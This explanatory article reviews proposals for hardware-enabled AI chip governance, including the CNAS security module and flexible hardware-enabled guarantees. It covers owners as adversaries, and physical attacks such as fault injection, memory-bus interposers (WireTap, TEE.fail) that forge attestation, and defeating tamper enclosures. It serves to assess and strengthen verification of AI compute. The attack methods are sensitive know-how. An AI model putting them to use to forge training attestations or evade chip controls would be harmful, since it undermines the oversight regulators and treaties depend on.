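# Can AI chip security resist tampering? The judgments of hardware-enabled governance researchers

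## What the reports propose and whom the chips must withstand

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor such as NVIDIA's H100 that is specialised for training and running AI models. Developers link thousands of these chips to train a frontier model. Training produces the model's weights, a set of numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The supply chain for the most advanced chips is concentrated in a few countries, so some researchers have proposed using the chips themselves to verify or enforce rules about AI. A chip with the right security features could give an outsider reliable evidence of what its owner computed on it, or could stop working when the owner breaks a rule. This field is called hardware-enabled governance. Its central difficulty is that the owner may want the mechanism to fail, and often keeps the chip in their own building, with the time and tools to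 tamper with it.

### The reports and their authors

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, on 8 January 2024. CNAS (2024) announced it as a collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that American export controls on chips must be broad to work, which hurts American firms and risks alienating partner countries, and that smugglers evade the controls anyway. They proposed on-chip governance mechanisms, their term for secure mechanisms on a chip or its associated hardware that help verify or enforce rules on the chip's use. These might do part of the export controls' job more precisely. They also expected later uses, including in international agreements on large training runs.

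The second group of documents, on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), started from international agreements. A short unsigned memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), sets two requirements. No technically viable method, even highly sophisticated physical tampering, may bypass the check without leaving the device permanently inoperable, and decision-makers must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. A fuller interim report by Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David "davidad" Dalrymple followed on 23 August 2024. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a possible design and assesses whether engineers could build it. Ammann and Dalrymple were both at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder.

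ARIA then commissioned a three-part successor, dated April 2025. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), gives the overview and credits Dalrymple with the original concept. The second, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers the engineering, and the third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers uses in international security. Aarne also worked on the CNAS report, so where it and the flexHEG series agree about tampering, they are not two independent teams reaching the same conclusion.

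### Firmware, attestation and licences

Both proposals build on features that many chips already have. Firmware is the low-level code that controls a device's basic functions. Under secure boot, the device checks its firmware at start-up and runs it only if it carries a digital signature from an authorised party, usually the manufacturer. The manufacturer makes the signature with a private key that it keeps secret. The device needs only the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one, so even an owner who knows exactly how the check works cannot forge a signature. Rollback protection stores a minimum version number on the device so that the owner cannot go back to an old, properly signed release with a known flaw.

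A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Confidential computing is the use of TEEs to protect data during processing. TEEs can also provide remote attestation, a signed report to a distant party of the software and configuration the device is running. Companies already use this kind of security. CNAS notes that Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and that many multiplayer games rely on a small security device in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

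Attestation alone can't stop anyone because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, a developer can run different software with no guarantees built in. The main candidate for enforcement is an operating licence, a renewable cryptographic permission without which a chip stops working. CNAS compares it to the product key that unlocks proprietary software. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licence and could withhold it from an owner who had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement or refused a legally required check.

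### The CNAS security module

CNAS combines these pieces in an example architecture for data-centre chips, which would mostly exclude consumer graphics cards. Its core is a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip. The module checks that the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware and software. Where the rules require an operating licence, it also checks that the chip has a current one, which the issuer can make specific to that chip. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating. Otherwise the chip runs, and the approved firmware and software enforce finer limits on use and attest to outsiders what the chip is doing.

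The first check also lets the manufacturer force users to install a patch when somebody finds a vulnerability in the firmware, because the module no longer accepts the old version. Patching does less for flaws in the module itself. An owner who can alter the module, or fake the signal it uses to release the chip, no longer needs a licence. CNAS names adequate hardware security as the main technical challenge and expects that closing the other gaps between this architecture and current chips will take moderate effort. It also wants a way to track who owns data-centre AI chips and, where the setting requires it, some form of inspection.

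Later work places enforcement deeper in the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) presents an off-switch built directly into the silicon as a defence against theft and diversion to unauthorised users.

### The flexHEG guarantee processor

The 2024 flexHEG design assigns the checking to a separate chip, which Petrie and colleagues called the secure processor and the 2025 reports call the guarantee processor. It sits between the accelerator and the outside world, so incoming and outgoing data pass through it. It can verify the source of incoming data, and it can sign outgoing data, encrypt them for a single recipient or hold them back. Both chips and the accelerator's memory are inside a secure enclosure, a physical housing that protects them from probing and modification. If sensors detect an attempt to breach the enclosure, a tamper response wipes the secret keys and, in the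 2024 version, permanently disables the accelerator. The 2025 overview makes disabling the accelerator optional.

The authors preferred a separate chip mainly because outsiders could audit it more easily than a block inside a proprietary accelerator. With a separate chip, however, someone who intercepts accelerators before assembly might obtain unrestricted chips, unless the designer cryptographically pairs each accelerator with its own processor so that neither works with a substitute.

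A limit on training compute shows how the parts would work together. Each guarantee processor attaches to every intermediate result a signed receipt that records how many floating-point operations (FLOP) produced that result. The next processor adds the work of its own accelerator and passes the receipt on. The receipt lists each source separately so that no work counts twice. At the end, the processors can certify that the total is below a threshold without revealing the exact figure. To enforce the limit, a processor blocks any operation that would take the total over it.

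Rules change through firmware updates, and this is where flexHEG differs most from the CNAS model, in which a manufacturer or regulator issues permissions. Each of *n* authorised parties holds a signing key, and the guarantee processor accepts an update only if at least *k* of them have signed it. In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, the processor first computes a hash of the new firmware, a short fingerprint that in practice no other firmware shares. It then checks each signature against the fingerprint and the signer's public key, skipping any from a party that is not on its list or that it has already counted. It accepts the update once *k* signatures have passed.

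With five states and *k* = 3, any three states can impose a rule on the others, but two cannot. More generally, any *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block a change by declining to sign. The threshold can vary with the type of change. A whole-system update might require a supermajority, while an adjustment within a fixed range might require a smaller majority. An update can even change the list of signers.

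Signed updates achieve little if the owner never installs them, so the design can add an expiring licence that names the minimum acceptable firmware version. If the accelerator runs too long without a new licence, measured by a protected clock or a count of operating cycles, the processor stops it. The licence can arrive by any channel, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. An owner with a three-month licence can ignore a new rule for up to three months, but much shorter licences burden the operator.

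Compulsory updates also raise the fear that the signers will keep tightening the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggested in 2024 that chips could always revert to a permanently approved baseline, such as one that limits only how many chips work together. Petrie and Aarne later saw a serious drawback, which is that nobody could patch a security flaw in the baseline without the users' cooperation.

Dalrymple's original vision was stricter than any of this. The device would apply a multilateral ruleset entirely on its own, without software bugs and impervious to physical tampering, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged key parts of that vision probably infeasible, at least for early versions. One reason was that a chip cannot observe malicious intent. Another was that the vision requires trust that the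 physical protections and the checking and update mechanisms are essentially flawless, and they thought nobody could justify such trust before widespread real-world use. They concluded that early flexHEGs will in practice need occasional physical inspections, which require a registry of owners and locations. In the August 2024 memo, avoiding registries and human inspections had been one of the attractions.

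### Who attacks the chip

CNAS uses "adversary" in the cybersecurity sense, to mean anyone who tries to circumvent or compromise the mechanism, such as a company evading a regulation. CNAS considers three contexts (minimally, covertly and openly adversarial) and says the defences a chip needs depend on which one it is used in.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who do not mind being seen. An enclosure that shows traces of tampering to a later inspector may deter a covert adversary, but against an overt one the hardware has to disable itself before the attacker gets through. They list six routes of attack: physical tampering, firmware vulnerabilities, loopholes in the rules, backdoors from the factory, secret changes to how chips connect, and theft of the keys that authorise devices. Even a perfect enclosure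 would leave most of these open. They then work through four scenarios.

In domestic oversight, an AI developer either holds the chips in its own data centre or uses them remotely through a cloud provider, which leaves it no hardware to open. Petrie and Aarne treat the developer as a covert adversary that can involve only a few trusted people, because any employee who knows about the tampering might expose it. Under random inspections, the company can also leave detectable signs of tampering on no more chips than it could plausibly report as lost. Their precedent is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in modifications that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

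Under treaty verification, a state bound by the treaty holds the chips. It would still tamper in secret, since open defiance would leave nothing to verify, but it might assign hundreds of specialists to the work. It may also have helped to design or manufacture the hardware. Petrie and Aarne imagine a government influencing the enclosure's design so that a particular kind of laser attack can defeat it, and they think it may be very difficult to protect against such planted weaknesses with confidence.

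Under treaty enforcement the holder is again a state, but one that may openly break its commitments. It could then put thousands of experts to work on its own chips. If they found a flaw in the guarantee logic, they might exploit it across the whole fleet. A physical attack is harder to scale, because its cost depends on the equipment, the time per chip and the share of chips that survive. Escaping a licence restriction might mean modifying thousands or millions of chips. The holder also has reason to be suspicious of the flexHEG hardware, since a rival state could hide a backdoor in it and use it to sabotage the accelerators.

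In the last scenario, defence of AI systems, the organisation that holds the chips wants the protection to work instead of trying to defeat it. The attackers are outsiders or rogue employees who want the model weights or other secrets, and they may need to compromise only one device.

Petrie and Aarne ask that circumvention not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, but they do not ask for absolute security. This standard is easier to meet when an attacker must defeat a large part of a fleet of chips than when defeating a single chip is enough.

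### The CNAS plan for a staged introduction

CNAS proposed introducing the mechanisms in stages, each useful before the next is ready. The first stage would use firmware updates to put an early operating licence on exported AI chips and link it to the terms of the export licence. CNAS recommended this as an extra precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion. This stage relies on the security features of existing commercial hardware, which manufacturers do not typically design to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

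Tamper-evident chips, on which tampering leaves lasting traces, would come next. CNAS thought this could be enough wherever inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Later chips would move towards tamper-proofing, which prevents tampering from succeeding, and so reduce the need for inspections. Nobody has shown that any AI chip is tamper-proof.

CNAS wanted the US Department of Commerce to base export licences for different destinations on the chip's security features. It wanted substantial testing before anyone relied on those features in harder settings, such as exports of controlled chips to China. It also called for official programmes that invite experts to attack the mechanisms and reward them for the flaws they find. As a first step, it suggested a public prize for breaking the hardware security features of AI chips already on sale.

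## Security features on today's AI chips and how physical attacks defeat them

CNAS judged that much of what on-chip governance needs is already in wide use, and that chips sold by AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA have many of the necessary features. But manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions to stop a well-resourced attacker who possesses the hardware, so CNAS thought the features needed hardening before anyone relied on them to enforce export controls.

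The examples behind the first half of the verdict vary in strength as evidence. On-chip mechanisms in the iPhone block unauthorised applications even if the owner wants them. The Trusted Platform Module, which many multiplayer games use to prevent cheating, also has to work against the computer's owner. Google, however, checks its own chips in its own data centres, so its success is little evidence of how secure a chip would be if an adversary held it. CNAS (2024) added that defence products already use variants of these mechanisms.

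The original CNAS report also reviews the track record of similar technology. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) thought its examples were good and singled out one of them, the iPhone's Secure Enclave, as a counter-example. The Secure Enclave has largely held up against attacks in recent years, while the security features on AI chips have a more mixed record.

### Secure boot and rollback protection

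*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how NVIDIA has built up firmware protection over several generations of its GPUs (graphics processing units, which it sells as AI accelerators). The V100 authenticated its start-up firmware, and the T4 encrypted it to make it harder for attackers to search it for flaws. The Ampere generation added an external microcontroller that checks whether NVIDIA has revoked the firmware. On the H100, circuitry on the chip itself verifies the GPU's identity and NVIDIA's signature on the firmware, then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset.

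NVIDIA concludes that the GPU will always run only authentic, uncorrupted firmware. That follows only if the chip checks the firmware's signature correctly, and an attacker with physical access can interfere with the check. In fault injection, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's operating conditions, often its supply voltage, so that the processor makes a mistake. A mistake during the signature check may cause the chip to accept unsigned firmware, without the attacker having to break the cryptography or steal a key. Petrie and Aarne describe fault injection as the most common physical attack on secure boot. They also mention a common defence, in which the chip repeats important steps and looks for inconsistent results.

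The boot protection on Microsoft's Xbox One went unbroken for more than a decade. Schneier recounts in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* that a hacker named Gaasedelen defeated it with two precisely timed voltage disturbances in succession, and had to develop new tools to see what the console was doing. The start-up code he attacked is built into the silicon, so Microsoft cannot rewrite it on consoles it has already sold.

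Rollback protection works only if the owner cannot lower the stored version number and the manufacturer raises it after each important fix. It does not protect against a flaw that only the attacker has found.

### Security processors inside the GPU

An NVIDIA GPU also contains small general-purpose processors that manage the rest of the chip. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each GPU has 10 to 40 of these cores, which are based on the open-source RISC-V design. Some of them make up the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver software on the host computer and can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. The security logic on these cores appears to be formally verified, meaning that engineers have proved mathematically that it meets its specification.

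Petrie and Aarne consider such processors especially promising for governance because they can read the chip's state directly, and because signals that never leave the silicon are harder to tamper with. New firmware could in principle make the processors require a licence. But this relies on secure boot, and anyone who gets unauthorised firmware past the boot check could gain the same wide access.

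Outsiders also struggle to examine these processors because the designs are proprietary. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study presented at the 2026 MLSys conference, found that NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the content of messages between the driver and the GPU System Processor but leaves some data about the message queue unencrypted. It concluded that NVIDIA secures bulk data but not always the context around it.

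### Confidential computing on the H100

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The typical customer rents a server and wants to hide its data from the cloud provider. The customer's work runs in a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. A TEE in the server's main processor (CPU) isolates that virtual machine from the host's software, and NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the isolation to the GPU. This mode requires a CPU with a suitable TEE, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

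An attacker could record data travelling between the two processors by placing a device called an interposer on the connection. NVIDIA encrypts this traffic with a key that the GPU shares with its driver in the virtual machine. It also changes an input to the encryption for every message, so that identical data produce different ciphertext each time. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that repeated ciphertext would be unacceptable because it could help an attacker learn about the system and its data.

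Before trusting the GPU, the customer requests an attestation, which is a signed report on the GPU's firmware and configuration. NVIDIA burns a private identity key into fuses on each H100 and destroys all other copies during manufacturing. The customer's software generates a random number of at least 128 bits, and the GPU includes it in the report so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. NVIDIA's attestation service then checks the signature, confirms that the certificates are still valid, and compares the measurements with reference values for that GPU and driver.

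These protections have limits even before anyone attacks them. The owner can switch the confidential mode off and use the H100 normally. In the eight-GPU Hopper configuration, traffic between GPUs is unencrypted, a gap that NVIDIA closed in the next generation, Blackwell. Data in the GPU's own memory is also unencrypted. *CloakLM* (2026) attributes this to performance, since a model needs its weights on every pass and encryption would slow each access. Access controls stop unauthorised code from reading that memory, but they do not protect the stored bits. The memory is in the same package as the GPU, which makes it harder to reach than memory on separate modules.

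NVIDIA's threat model puts "basic physical attacks" in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. The wording was the same in July 2023 for the H100 and in August 2025, when NVIDIA extended the document to Blackwell. One goal in both versions is to stop interposers on the GPU connection or the server's DDR memory from leaking data or code. NVIDIA controls only part of this protection, because the CPU vendor supplies the encryption for the server's memory, which holds the virtual machine's data.

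In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne considered software that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing to verify AI workloads using TEEs. In EQTY's approach, hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software that a training run starts with, and another key signs the code and data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check how someone trained a model. Petrie and Aarne thought that developers could introduce such software fairly soon, but that it was "probably not secure against sophisticated actors" with unrestricted physical access to the hardware. They thought it might be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the checks. For international agreements, they saw it as a stopgap, preferably combined with tamper evidence, extra sensors and intelligence agencies looking for cheating.

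### TEE.fail

Within six months, academic researchers had shown that an attacker with modest resources could do it. On 30 September 2025 they disclosed WireTap, which used an interposer on a server's memory to extract a signing key from SGX, an older Intel TEE. The equipment cost under $1,000 and the attack took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. Other researchers also used an interposer in their attack, Battering RAM, which broke both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, according to Slashdot's summary, *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security*. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

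TEE.fail, disclosed on 28 October 2025, extended WireTap to servers with newer DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues, mostly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, report breaking SGX and TDX on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5. Intel lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected too. Earlier work had put the cost of a memory interposition set-up at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built one for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, and they say a hobbyist could do the same.

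The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the attack takes about three minutes. An outsider would have to get into the data centre, but an owner who wants to cheat already has both kinds of access.

TEE.fail exploits the server processors' deterministic memory encryption, a weakness that NVIDIA had avoided on its own connections. The same data at the same location always produce the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting anything and, by watching a cryptographic operation, work out the secret key in use. Chuang and colleagues describe this encryption as a step back from Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers, which Intel gave up so that it could protect far more memory.

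On Intel systems, the researchers recovered the key on which attestation depends from a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. With that key they could sign any report, including one falsely stating that a TEE was protecting a virtual machine. On AMD systems, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine, despite a recent AMD feature meant to hide the virtual machine's encrypted contents. They also took a secret directly out of a working application, the blockchain system Secret, so better protection for the attestation keys would not have been enough.

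Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking the GPU, while running workloads with no TEE protection. Before a customer sends secrets such as the key that decrypts a model, NVIDIA's service checks the GPU's report together with evidence from the CPU's TEE, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The team could forge the CPU's evidence, and they presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. This worked because NVIDIA's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, according to the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

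Tying each report to one virtual machine would stop the borrowing, but it would not fix the CPU problem. The virtual machine also holds the key to the encrypted GPU traffic, and an attacker who secretly runs it without protection can read that key.

For governance, TEE.fail mainly weakens verification. A developer with a stolen CPU key could run one workload and attest to another, so a signed training record would be much weaker evidence of what was run. The attack did not extract the H100's identity key or defeat its secure boot, so it could not by itself defeat an operating licence enforced by the GPU's own firmware. Fault injection or flaws in the firmware still might.

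### Whose job it is to stop physical attacks

Intel and AMD do not plan to defend against this. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that no update to the processor's internal code can change how current CPUs encrypt memory, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

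The vendors' position is reasonable if the data centre operator is trustworthy and guards the building. But many customers buy TEEs so that they do not have to trust the operator, and some marketing encourages this. The Ars Technica article quotes NVIDIA as claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". NVIDIA's white paper makes a weaker claim, and NVIDIA relies on CPU vendors to protect the server's memory. Those vendors exclude the attack from their threat models.

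Some users of TEEs have responded by accepting attestations only from machines in a known cloud facility, or from a list of individual CPUs in places they consider secure. This works for a customer who trusts a cloud provider, but it is much less useful for an export control or a treaty, because the known location may be the adversary's own data centre.

More recent research has not closed the gap. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large generative models on the H100, still leaves memory interposers and the physical swapping of GPUs out of scope. Attacks that run as software on the GPU have also multiplied. *GPUBreach* (2026) gains unauthorized privileges on a GPU using Rowhammer, a technique in which repeated access to one part of a memory chip corrupts neighbouring data. *PAGE404* (2026) breaks the isolation between users of the same GPU and cites GPUThor, another Rowhammer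 attack, on GPUs with error-correcting memory. These attacks target privileges and isolation rather than secure boot, but someone who owns the machine can run any software on it and can easily repeat software attacks.

The Vera Rubin NVL72, a system from NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, joins 72 GPUs and 36 of the company's own Vera CPUs in a single security domain, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Its customers no longer depend on Intel's or AMD's memory encryption. Chuang and colleagues did not test Vera. NVIDIA promises protection from the infrastructure provider but does not mention physical attacks there.

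### Rohlf's objection and the case for hardening

Rohlf published his critique in April 2024, before any of these attacks. He compared hardware-enabled governance to digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of films and games. He argued that the iPhone's record is a weak guide to the security of such hardware, because bypassing an export control has far greater consequences than unlocking a phone, so an adversary would invest far more in it. He thought physical attacks would usually be possible for a state that can buy devices in large quantities. Such a state could also extract the firmware and search it for flaws, or try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. He added that patching would be harder than usual because the adversary would have the device.

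The Xbox One's security held up against hobbyists for ten years. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one arrives, so protection that lasted as long as the console's would outlive an AI chip's strategic value. But a games console probably never attracted the laboratories and staff that a government could assign to attacking its AI chips, so similar protection might not last even three years against a state.

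Rohlf also proposed that defeating the mechanism should be extremely expensive, and that the cost should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. A mechanism fails this test if every chip shares a programming error, because an attacker who finds it once can use it on all of them. A design that forces the attacker to extract a unique key from each chip with custom equipment does much better.

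TEE.fail does badly on this test because one stolen Intel key can sign false reports for any number of machines. A regulator could limit the damage by rejecting reports that reuse a CPU identity across servers, so that an attacker would need closer to one attack per machine. A large data centre could afford even that, since the equipment is reusable and costs under $1,000, and the work takes a few minutes. Fault injection against secure boot is probably closer to what Rohlf wanted, since the attacker normally has to repeat it on each chip, unless it exposes something that works on all of them.

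CNAS agreed with much of this diagnosis but was more hopeful about the remedy. It estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security, including tamper evidence and tamper-proofing, in 18 months to four years of involved effort. As an incentive, it proposed that the US government promise chip firms future access to export markets if they built in specified security features. It wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to run red-teaming (attacks by experts) and bug bounties (rewards for reported flaws). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which grew out of an August 2024 workshop, likewise calls robust anti-tamper techniques essential, potentially against state-level actors.

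TEE.fail supports CNAS's case for paying people to attack these products, since a small academic team with a tiny budget found a weakness the vendors had left open. But bug bounties work best for flaws that a manufacturer can patch, and nobody can patch the memory encryption in the Intel processors already sold. Testing for flaws in silicon therefore has to happen before mass production. Even then, surviving a bounty programme shows only that a product withstood the effort the reward attracted, and Rohlf's point was that a state would spend much more.

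## Enclosures that record tampering or disable the chip

Chip vendors rely on a data centre's guards to prevent physical attacks, but governance researchers can't, because the adversary may own the data centre. They propose putting the chip in an enclosure that either records a break-in or disables the chip when one occurs.

### Seals and cameras

The simplest enclosure is a closed server with a seal that nobody can remove without leaving marks, watched by cameras around the clock. Inspectors already monitor nuclear material this way. Petrie and Aarne think data centres could adapt the methods fairly easily, since they typically have cameras. A tamper-evident enclosure probably doesn't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism, but it does need inspectors with access.

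A skilled attacker can also defeat a seal without leaving marks. Petrie and Aarne cite research suggesting that this is possible with some Cold War seals. They doubt that anyone could do it to a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed, and suggest layering several kinds of protection. Repairs are harder to deal with, because a technician who replaces a failed part has a legitimate reason to open a sealed server. Petrie and Aarne therefore want maintenance procedures that cannot serve as cover for tampering. Aarne's talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* extends the approach to a whole data centre, with tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access.

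### Meshes, radio and batteries

A tamper-responsive enclosure must detect an attack while it is happening. Some designs run a conductor back and forth through the walls and continuously measure its capacitance or resistance. A drill that cuts the conductor changes the reading and triggers the response. Another method measures how radio waves behave inside the enclosure, since an object that enters will disturb them. Petrie and Aarne cite a radio prototype that researchers had tested only with metallic probes, so it is unclear how well it would detect other materials.

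Some attacks can be carried out without making a hole in the enclosure, so the designs add sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances, temperature and how fast the temperature changes. Several sensors should be able to trigger the tamper response independently, so that an attacker cannot stop it by disabling a single controller.

The sensors need power even when the chip is in a lorry or a warehouse. The August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, suggests using batteries or supplying power during shipment, much as refrigerated transport does. It also proposes a fail-safe circuit that holds back the destructive mechanism only while the circuit has power. An attacker would then gain nothing by draining the battery, but an accidental battery failure would also destroy a working accelerator.

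### Enclosures that generate a secret key

A physically unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery. Whenever the device needs its secret key, it derives the key by measuring tiny manufacturing variations that differ from one device to the next, so it never has to store the key. Petrie and Aarne suggest measuring the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall. Damaging the wall changes the measurements and so destroys the key, and without the key the device cannot sign attestations or decrypt important data.

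Deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors react within milliseconds, so a PUF alone could miss a fast attack. Losing the key stops the accelerator only if the key protected something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware or calibration values. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker might need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock all of its devices, and that a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. The key also travels along wires and sits in registers while the device uses it, and an attacker might read it there with a microscopic probe or a laser. One defence is to lay out the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF.

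### Ways to disable a chip

If the aim is to protect secrets, the device can respond to tampering by erasing its keys and data. The operator also has to learn of the tampering, so that nobody trusts the device again. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any that stops sending it. Erasure is not enough to enforce a limit on use, because the attacker wants an accelerator that still computes without its guarantee logic.

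Petrie and colleagues looked most closely at antifuses. An antifuse starts as a gap in a circuit, and a high voltage closes the gap permanently. A designer would scatter thousands or millions of them through the chip so that closing them disables components such as the multiplication circuits. Nearby capacitors would store the energy to close them. Manufacturers could build this with standard processes, but only into a new chip design. Petrie and colleagues were also unsure whether an automated focused ion beam, a tool that edits microscopic circuits, could repair the antifuses quickly. Burying the antifuses far below the surface would make repair harder.

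Large capacitors could instead send a damaging surge through critical parts of the chip. This needs no change to the accelerator's silicon, so Petrie and Aarne consider it a good option for existing designs. Manufacturers could also add nanothermite, a reactive material that burns intensely after a small electrical pulse, during packaging. Burning it would leave no doubt that the chip was disabled and might prevent an adversary from studying the design, but adding it complicates manufacturing and raises safety concerns.

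*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the Security BSides conference in Las Vegas, reports six attempts to destroy an NVIDIA P100, an older accelerator, with commercial detonators. Two pulverised the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had little clear effect. The result depended on where the detonator was placed. The talk puts the cost at about $9 a unit and calls the method suitable for immediate deployment. That seems premature, because users would need permits and trained staff, and a housing safe enough to ship without special handling has yet to be developed. The experimenters also set off each charge themselves, so the trials did not test whether an enclosure can detect an intruder in time.

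### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Secure enclosures have mostly protected small cryptographic processors, which give off far less heat than an AI chip. Petrie and colleagues calculated how hot an AI chip would get if the enclosure wall sat directly on it and carried its heat away. The temperature difference across the wall is *qL*/*k*, where *q* is the heat flow per unit area, *L* is the wall's thickness and *k* is its thermal conductivity. A chip that gives off 700 W through an 820 mm² die produces about 854,000 W per square metre. Across 2 cm of copper, which has a conductivity of 401 W per metre per kelvin, the difference is about 42 °C, so the die reaches 62 °C if the outside of the copper is at 20 °C.

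A GPU can run at that temperature, but the estimate is rough. It leaves out the joints between layers and any sensing mesh in the path of the heat, both of which would make the chip hotter. It also ignores heat spreading sideways through the copper, which would make the chip cooler. The paper concludes from the estimate that a wall in this position must be thin and conduct heat very well, and it calls for thermal calculations for specific designs.

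The alternative is to put the cooling system inside the enclosure and let only the heat out. For air cooling, the wall could be a metallised foam that lets air through but has no straight path for a tool, with a radio sensor to detect changes to its shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop at the boundary. Petrie and Aarne think designs should ideally work with both methods, since some newer systems, such as NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, need liquid piped directly to the chips.

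The size of the enclosure involves another tradeoff. If each enclosure holds one accelerator, technicians can swap a faulty unit much as they do now. An enclosure around a server tray or a rack is quicker to design and deploy because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But an attacker who opens it can reach every accelerator inside, and its larger surface has more room for flaws.

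Large enclosures also make hardware failures much harder to manage. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) uses data from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 96 a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 29 days. Some failures would need only a restart, but others would gradually reduce the capacity of a rack that nobody may open. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators. That would be easier in the NVL72, where the chips connect through central switches, than in the grid layout of Google's own accelerators, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

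False alarms are especially damaging when the response is permanent. If each enclosure misfired once in 100 years on average, an operator with 100,000 of them would lose about 1,000 working accelerators a year. Petrie and colleagues give no measured rate, but they say it will depend on how engineers calibrate the sensors, and that high GPU temperatures may upset the calibration. More sensitive sensors catch more attacks but also misfire more often. An enemy might also try to set off the response deliberately across a whole data centre, so Petrie and colleagues require that nobody be able to trigger it at scale.

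### The evidence from certified enclosures

The best evidence that enclosures work comes from devices certified to level 4, the highest grade of FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. These devices detect and respond to physical intrusion. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four of them, sold by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any. But the makers publish little about how the protection works, so outsiders have a poor basis for judging how well it would resist an attack by a state.

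Petrie and Aarne add in a footnote that someone broke an older IBM coprocessor, the IBM 4758, which was the first device to pass level 4 of the original standard. Their source, the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001), describes an attack by Mike Bond and Richard Clayton on the banking software that ran on the device. An insider needed about 20 minutes of access, one person's permission to combine parts of keys, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. The attacker used the software's own commands to make the device export its keys and never opened the casing. Bond and Clayton wrote that no physical attack on the device was known.

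The footnote is therefore a warning about the software inside enclosures rather than evidence against the enclosures themselves. IBM replied that the attack did not affect the hardware's certification. Bond and Clayton agreed, but they complained that the marketing of the certificate hid the fact that the banking software had no similar validation. A flexHEG could have the same problem, because a certificate for its enclosure would not show whether a sequence of permitted commands could get past the guarantee processor's checks.

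### A less confident verdict on states

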